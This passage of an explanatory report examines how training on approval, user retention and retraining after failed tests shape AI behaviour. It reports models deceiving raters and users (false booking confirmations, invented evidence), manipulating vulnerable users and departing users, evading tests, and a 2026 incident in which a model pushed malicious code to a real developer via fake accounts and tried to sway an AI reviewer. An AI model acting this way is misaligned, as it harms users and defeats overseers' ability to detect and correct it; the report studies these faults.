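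That made nine comparisons, three models on three tests. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of them, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In every comparison, the copy from just before preference training already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score of the copy from just after it. The largest late increase came from somewhere else entirely. OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. (On this test, 50% would be neutral.)

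These results weaken the common view that RLHF is the main cause of sycophancy, but they do not rule out human approval as a cause. Other AI models wrote many of the example conversations. Those models had been through preference training and may have passed on some sycophancy from it, though this could not be checked. Yang and colleagues found that in all three models' preference data, the preferred answers activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did. The three models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion weights. Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results in Claude 2, which was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and some forms of sycophancy then increased during training.

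Ratings from an AI judge can introduce the same bias through the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained versions of a small Llama model on such criteria for 20 values, and others on opposite criteria. Those trained on the original criteria agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite criteria. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and with 20 random values the differences went in both directions.

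### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

Sycophancy takes advantage of what raters like, but training might also take advantage of what they fail to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

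The researchers trained each question-answering model with one of two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

Thirty-five human evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide whether each answer about a story was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how often people accepted wrong ones.

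| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved of their work more often. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong work rose by about 24 percentage points on questions and 18 on programming. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that had more tangled logic and often passed every test the evaluators thought of. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's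 programs, so the extra mistakes did not come from laziness. Wen and colleagues called the effect "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended", because they believed ordinary training had produced it without anyone trying to.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the training was ordinary. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their copy of the question-answering model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They found the cause in the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens (short fragments of text), although the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o rated the remaining text as insufficient to answer the question in 86–88% of the examples. The reward model received only the question, the two choices and the argument, without any of the story.

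Under those conditions the model could rarely find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise one, so the model could earn a higher reward only by sounding more convincing. Chandna and colleagues fixed the Chatbot Arena version of the experiment by giving both models the full story, switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and having the model reason step by step. Accuracy then rose during training from 49%, about the level of guessing, to 72%. In the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

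Another run kept the new model but restored the shortened stories and the blind reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests the original pattern depended partly on the older model or the way it was prompted.

In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the repaired model's wrong answers. They also did not retrain with the other reward model for questions, which produced the 24-point rise, even though it too lacked the story. They checked the programming setup without rerunning the full experiment, and found that it cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense, unreadable code.

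Wen's team replied that the missing information was part of the design. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long text either, that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story, and that many companies cut off long inputs during training. They stood by their claim but accepted that people may draw the line between intended and unintended effects differently. Chandna and colleagues answered that the judges in the earlier research had other aids, and that the original paper did not mention these limits.

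The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained only to be persuasive. This is a realistic danger when neither the model nor its rater can find out the truth. But the question-answering experiment provides little evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers try to give both of them the relevant documents. The programming result has been challenged less so far, mainly because nobody has rerun the experiment.

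### Training on the user's own feedback

Chandna and colleagues do not doubt that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They think the danger is greater when the approval comes from users, whose feedback costs a company nothing and reflects what its customers enjoy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied this by training Llama 3 8B, a small model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They built four kinds of conversation:

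- In therapy conversations, a user wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage it.
- In booking conversations, the user asked for a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling.
- In advice conversations, the user was undecided about a harmful act, such as trying smoking, and gave better ratings afterwards if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
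- In political conversations, the user's question revealed an opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

These habits appeared after only a few rounds of training. Next, the researchers made most of the therapy users reward good advice and only some reward encouragement. Even when just 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. An average over typical users would also miss the problem, since 98% of them received normal answers.

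Two obvious remedies worked poorly. The researchers made ordinary safety examples up to 75% of the training data, but the model still encouraged harm in therapy conversations. It scored better on the standard tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. The researchers also used another AI model to screen out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and in the booking task it stopped the false confirmations. But the model then learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The screening model was less likely to flag this, and users would find it harder to detect.

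The users were simulated, most by Llama 3 8B and the rest by GPT-4o mini, and the researchers decided in advance what the users would reward. The experiment therefore shows how training responds to bad feedback, but not how much bad feedback real people give. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice conversations were unrealistic, because the harmful choice always turned out to be pleasant. They argue that a small minority of susceptible users is enough to cause the problem. For scale, 2% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would have been 10 million, though far fewer would have been asking for help with an addiction.

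Real conversations may also contain fainter clues about which users are susceptible than the experiment did. The experiment's background text for susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the model still learned to target them when the researchers removed the explicit hints. The booking result doesn't depend on identifying susceptible users, because almost anybody would be pleased to hear that a flight is booked, and would learn otherwise only after rating the conversation.

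### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, on April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version had been trained on real users' clicks. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI rewards its models based on several signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI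 believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The update then generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable results and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

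The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault because it measured whether users liked the model, which is also what training had rewarded. A model that has learned to please people will pass such a test because it pleases them. The hand testers judged whether the model behaved as it should, and they were the only ones who noticed anything wrong before launch.

After launch, OpenAI recognised the problem from a weekend of usage data, feedback and internal reports. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and started restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. Human selection therefore corrected itself quickly in this case, but the fault was unusually easy to notice. The cause remains somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI called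 its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

OpenAI mentioned that a chatbot's memory of its user sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a related effect in 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, using messages written to tempt a model into agreeing when it shouldn't. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Adding somebody else's profile had little effect. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% for the most open users.

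Without profiles, sycophancy rates for individual models ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The test used invented users and deliberately tempting messages, so it can't show how often sycophancy happens in daily use. But the rates vary too widely for sycophancy to be an unavoidable result of building a chatbot, and several Claude models were close to zero.

### Informed raters and pleased users

Williams and colleagues give a reason to expect less manipulation from training on paid raters than from training on user feedback. A model usually has no information about the rater who will score its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share. Users reveal their opinions, moods and personal history in the conversation, and the model can adapt to each user. This protection disappears when paid raters hold the conversations themselves, as some of Anthropic's did. Users also have a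 personal stake in the answer that a stranger reading the conversation lacks. For example, someone who describes a quarrel with a friend may want support more than a fair verdict.

However, raters who are paid and have no personal stake may still not know enough to judge an answer. The crowdworkers who judged misconceptions for Sharma and colleagues had no reference material, and they fell for some persuasive falsehoods. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for true correctness instead of apparent correctness, accuracy improved, and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. Together with the repaired experiment, this suggests that approval training improves accuracy when whoever gives the reward can tell right answers from wrong ones.

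The model also has to be able to produce a right answer. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and let a judge pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth still picked a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the replies were truthful. The shortened stories limited the question-answering model in the same way, so it could not have learned to be right even from a perfect rater.

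Informed judgement is expensive. Wen and colleagues paid up to $9 for one ten-minute check of a program, while a user's thumbs-up is free. Users eventually learn whether the advice worked, which no paid rater knows, but they usually click long before then. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should catch the false booking confirmation, since the traveller finds out at the airport, but not the wrong sales tax in the shopkeeper's spreadsheet, unless somebody discovers the error.

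## What happens when users and customers decide which systems last?

After a model is trained and released, a second round of selection begins, in which users and customers decide how long to keep using it. Because they make this choice repeatedly, small differences in retention add up. If 90% of one chatbot's subscribers renew each month and 95% of a rival's do, after a year the first has kept about 28% of its original subscribers and the second about 54%.

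Several groups make these choices, and what they reward can differ from what does users lasting good:

- Users return to a system they enjoy, find handy or have got used to. They may also return because they feel attached to it, even if it is bad for them.
- Firms renew a contract if the system does well on whatever they measure, or if replacing it would mean rewriting the software around it. The manager who signs the renewal may never see the mistakes.
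- Developers keep a model that earns more than it costs and causes little trouble. They may also train its successor on its conversations, and heavy users supply more of those than people who get an answer and leave.
- Programmers adapt an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, if its licence, size and test scores suit them. The people who use the adapted version may not know what it descends from.

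A trait can also spread because many people make the same change when they adapt models, even if models with that trait have no more descendants than others. The drift towards English that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face is an example of this transmission bias.

### Chatbots trained to hold attention

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe an early experiment that explicitly aimed to keep users' attention. They worked with Chai, an app where people talk to invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. For their chatbot, they fine-tuned a small language model on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland.

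Ranking answers by hand was slow and expensive, so the researchers took their labels from what users did. One label marked an answer as good if the user kept talking afterwards, and another marked it as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different answer. The researchers trained small reward models to predict these labels. The chatbot then wrote four answers to each message, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's weights stayed the same.

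In the main test, separate groups of new users talked to different versions for 30 days. The table compares each version with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
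| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to about 13%. Other versions lengthened conversations by up to 70%. But the reward model that lengthened conversations most in this test did least to bring people back, so conversation length was an imperfect guide even to the company's interest. Irvine and colleagues took engagement and entertainment as the goal and did not measure whether users were better off.

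*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a deployed chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, which users can leave on a message. The researchers compared three versions on at least a million prompts each. Users left more Love reactions when training had given more weight to predicted Love reactions. However, the version trained with the most weight on them began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people like to react to a friendly goodbye. A reward for conversation length would have discouraged this.

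### Companion apps

Some companion apps, by contrast, try to keep users from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and looked for attempts to make the user stay, such as guilt-tripping, acting needy or hinting at something interesting to come.

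They found such attempts in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, made none. Chai had the lowest rate of the other five despite its earlier work on engagement, so a company's interest in engagement does not reliably predict how often its app makes these attempts. The audit also can't show whether training selected the messages, a designer asked for them, or the models learned them from fiction.

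To test whether the messages work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative replies tested kept people longer. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect, and many people answered out of politeness while repeating that they had to go. In a follow-up experiment, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen.

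Keeping customers in a chat longer may not keep them subscribed, because they may resent being held back. The researchers therefore showed a short exchange to another 1,137 people and asked how likely they would be to stop using such an app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 when the companion pretended to grab the user's arm, and 70 when it begged the user not to leave. For the curiosity hook it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral goodbye, even though people rated the hook as more manipulative. If real customers act the same way, they will drive out the crude tactics and leave the most effective one in place. However, the study measured only intentions after a single imagined exchange.

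A longer experiment suggests that people can become attached to an AI companion while enjoying it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship.

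In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. But people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this gap grew over the month. They did not find these versions any more helpful, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", and conclude that the short-term preferences used in training overestimate how much people will like such behaviour later. Moderately relationship-seeking models also appealed to people more than the most intense one.

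Evidence from real users over a longer period is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 108 had stopped using it. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, but those who had used it mainly for companionship or had confided in it more were no more likely to. Sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being, mostly among people who spent less time with others in person. The researchers accounted for earlier well-being, but they measured later use, social life and well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness may have led people to use the app.

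*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions and found that 71% mentioned no harm, while 9.5% described emotional dependency or addiction. Most posts in a community like this come from people who are still attached, so those who left unhappy are probably underrepresented.

### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

The best-known fight over keeping a model concerned GPT-4o. OpenAI had already withdrawn a sycophantic April 2025 update to it. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most people's ChatGPT accounts. The programmer Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and some stopped paying, Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers.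 Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". He later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout", according to Fortune (2025).

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about the typical user. People were also angry about how OpenAI had behaved. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of roughly 57,000 posts, users discussed the company's response and trustworthiness slightly more often than their experiences with the model.

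A *Wall Street Journal* report of February 2026, republished by the newspaper To Vima, traced GPT-4o's appeal to its training. People who had worked on the model said that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates. They also said that staff credited the model with large increases in daily users. In October 2025, Altman said GPT-4o was harming some users but promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now.

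On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and newer models now offered what its fans had asked for. The *Journal*'s sources said OpenAI was also retiring the model because the company had found its potential for harm difficult to contain. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and a killing. More than 20,000 people signed petitions to save the model, but OpenAI retired it on schedule.

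The 0.1% understates how many people wanted GPT-4o. Only subscribers could use it, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, the *Journal* estimated that the figure could represent hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI decided the price, the default and the menu, so it influenced the usage figures it then cited. The protest had kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months, but the company made the final decision.

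Some of GPT-4o's traits outlasted it. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. A trait can therefore spread to new models because people miss it in an old one, even if the developer copies no weights. The new models can also be short-lived. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o.

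People would fight to keep a model that had truly helped them as well as one that had merely pleased them, so the strength of the protest can't show how much good or harm GPT-4o did overall. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that the campaign was itself evidence of the problem, because GPT-4o had catered to people's preferences so well that they resisted its retirement. One user told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, while a lawsuit alleged that it had coached another user towards it, and these accounts could both be true.

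The campaign continued, and 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a proposal from October 2026 that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights, without its training data or methods. OpenAI would then no longer control whether the model stays available, since anyone with suitable computers could run, copy or adapt it. While the weights stay private, even adapted versions depend on OpenAI. Under the company's current retirement schedule, developers will lose access to the last general-purpose versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, and customers' fine-tuned copies of them will stop working too.

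### When reliability wins

Users also abandon systems that give bad answers. In the Chai experiment, avoiding answers that users rejected improved retention about twice as much as prolonging the conversation did. Irvine and colleagues also found that avoiding answers rated one or two stars lengthened conversations more than pursuing the top rating of four. In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants found a relationship-seeking model more engaging but not more helpful, so a customer choosing by helpfulness would have had no reason to prefer it.

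Professional customers are better placed to choose this way. OpenAI advises developers who are changing models to run typical requests through both and compare the answers, speed and cost. A firm that knows the right answers to its test requests can select for accuracy much more directly than a user who clicks a thumbs-up. But firms also keep models because switching is inconvenient. Developers will have had access to GPT-4o for 11 months after its removal from ChatGPT, partly because they need time to adapt their software. And a firm with a poor measure can be fooled as easily as anyone, as the defect-finding system showed.

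Lawsuits and bad publicity can count against a model that its users love. Plaintiffs' lawyers say their suits pushed OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. The model's usage was also low, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the legal risk mattered. A company's business model may also make a difference. Flourish, the one companion app that let users leave without pressuring them to stay, is a public benefit corporation, which must legally consider the public good, and it sold no premium extras. One app is too few to show that its business model was the reason.

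The balance probably varies between markets. Companion apps have the clearest incentive to foster attachment, because their income depends on how much time people spend with them. General-purpose assistants face both pressures. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, though OpenAI retired the assistant best known for it. Accuracy should matter most to firms that check results, but this is only an expectation, because there is little public evidence from 2026 on why firms renew or cancel.

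Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* argues that competition limits an AI's character only loosely. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok differ noticeably, and all have found customers. A user who is mildly annoyed when an assistant encourages reflection may not bother to switch, so a developer can often keep some behaviour that is good for people but not especially popular. Loose limits can also let faults persist. Forethought's researchers point out that markets put little direct pressure on how an AI behaves in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis, because customers almost never see it in one.

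## What happens when systems caught misbehaving are discarded or retrained?

Developers and outside testers create situations that customers rarely see, in which a model has a chance to cheat, lie or break a rule. If they catch it misbehaving, they may discard or retrain it.

Discarding or retraining systems caught misbehaving favours different traits than selecting for approval does. Approval comes in degrees, so training keeps pushing a model towards whatever raters like. A test for faults usually ends in a pass or a fail, and being likeable doesn't help a model pass. But a model also passes if the test misses its faults, so selecting against detected faults favours models that evade detection.

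### A thousand candidates

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 900 are sound, 90 have obvious faults and 10 have hidden faults. A test wrongly flags 2% of the sound models, and it catches 90% of the obvious faults but only 10% of the hidden ones. It therefore flags 100 models, of which 18 are sound, 81 have obvious faults and 1 has a hidden fault.

| | Sound | Obvious faults | Hidden faults | Faulty share |
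|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 900 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| After discarding the flagged models | 882 | 9 | 9 | 2% |
| After retraining the flagged models | 957 | 9 | 34 | 4.3% |

Discarding works well here, cutting the number of faulty models from 100 to 18. But the share of faults that are hidden rises from a tenth to half, because discarding mostly removes the models whose faults the test can detect. A developer who knows that only 2% of the models are faulty may not realise that the usual test would miss half of them.

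Hidden faults have not become more common among the models as a whole, though, since 1% of models had them before the test and 1% have them afterwards. Under the Price equation, the change in this share depends on the covariance between having a hidden fault and surviving. That covariance is zero here because models with hidden faults survive 90% of the time, which is also the average survival rate. Discarding makes hidden faults more common overall only if models that have them survive more often than average. For example, if 500 of the 1,000 candidates had obvious faults and 10 had hidden ones, discarding would raise the share with hidden faults from 1% to about 1.7%.

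Training a leading model is so expensive that developers have a strong reason to retrain a flagged model rather than discard it. Suppose retraining repairs 70% of the faulty models that the test flagged. In the other 30%, it removes only what the test could detect and leaves a hidden fault. It does not harm the 18 sound models flagged by mistake. Retraining then adds about 25 hidden faults to the 9 that the test missed, raising the total from the original 10 to about 34. Every model now has exactly one successor, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero and the whole increase is transmission bias.

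Hidden faults are more than three times as common among the models left after retraining as among those left after discarding, but the developer could easily overlook this. If the same test ran again with the same error rates, it would flag 3.1% of the models left after retraining and 3.0% of those left after discarding.

All these numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends most on the 30%. Retraining would leave fewer hidden faults than there were at the start only if it gave hidden faults to fewer than about one in 82 of the faulty models it worked on. The large number of obvious faults also matters, because retraining converts some of them into hidden ones. Repeating the cycle with the same test leaves about 34 hidden faults again after the second round, since few obvious faults remain to convert, and later rounds slowly reduce the number. This assumes that each hidden fault has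 a fresh 10% chance of being caught in every round. If the test always misses the same faults, repeating it will not help.

A different test could reverse the result. If the developer checked the retrained models with a second test and discarded those it flagged, that test would have to catch just over 70% of the hidden faults to bring their number below 10. Retraining that repairs the cause of a fault would also reverse the result, and developers have some control over whether it does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) found that training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits, while training on the reasons for good behaviour generalised better. More generally, a model penalised for visible signs of cheating can learn to cheat without showing them.

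### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Evolution has produced this kind of evasion without any retraining. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects stories from researchers whose simulations surprised them. One came from Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Organisms that performed certain tasks received extra computing time, so they copied themselves faster.

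Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, which required keeping them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then, to Ofria's confusion, began to rise.

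The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test, and then replicated quickly everywhere else. Ofria changed the inputs to match the random ones in the main environment. This helped, but organisms that performed the speed-boosting tasks only part of the time could still pass by luck. He solved the problem by tracking how fast organisms replicated in the main environment and removing any that would have outpaced their ancestors there.

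The organisms came to hide their speed because the ones that showed it were deleted. They didn't know they were being tested, and nobody rewarded them for hiding. But they also had many generations and a constant supply of mutations, which an AI company choosing among a dozen versions of a model does not have. If none of the dozen has a well-hidden fault, discarding some of them cannot create one. Retraining is more likely than discarding to produce evasive AI systems, because it changes the model after every failure.

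### Can models tell when they are being tested?

Ofria's organisms passed the test because something in it differed from their usual environment. Language models can detect much subtler differences. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is probably being tested.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use, and asked how likely each one was to be a test. The score was how often a model rated a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a small group of people scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts in which an AI used tools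 to carry out a task. Models could also often say what a test was meant to measure.

In that experiment, researchers asked models directly whether they were looking at a test. The results do not show how often models consider the possibility unprompted, or whether they behave differently when they do. Researchers learned more about both questions in 2026, after a test went wrong.

### The July 2026 incident

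The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks by having them break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. In July 2026 it ran seven models a total of 122 times, after deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), models took 19 forbidden actions on the real internet across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

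In the worst case, during an exercise meant to measure hacking skill, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then targeted a software project outside the exercise, maintained by a real developer. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. Another developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, but Mythos 5 kept trying until its run reached the length limit. Nobody approved the code, and UK AISI found no real harm. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute discovered the problem through evidence from outside the exercise, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on July 28.

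Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum reports that in five of the eight less serious runs, Mythos 5 expected another AI to review its code and tried to influence that reviewer.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's own study, examined whether that was an honest mistake. In a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary so that it does not run out of room. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting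 or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue, with another AI system simulating the responses from the outside world so that nothing reached the internet.

The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 directly in separate runs. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would break the rules and harm a real person. Yet when it continued the task without being questioned, it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

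Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap, all from Anthropic. Still, a developer who tested Mythos 5 by interviewing it might have passed it, even though watching it work would have revealed the attacks.

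Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the presence of a file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no details of the training to confirm this.

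If it is right, the same habit could also make a fault harder to detect. Some developers use a second AI system to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. A model that has convinced itself that its victim is imaginary will leave few such signs. Anthropic concluded that, for this reason, its monitor would probably have missed another incident involving Mythos 5.

### Why did newer Claude models do better?

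To find out how common such attacks are, the researchers built 100 simulated exercises, each with a permitted target and an opportunity to attack an outsider instead. They ran eight models and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
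| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

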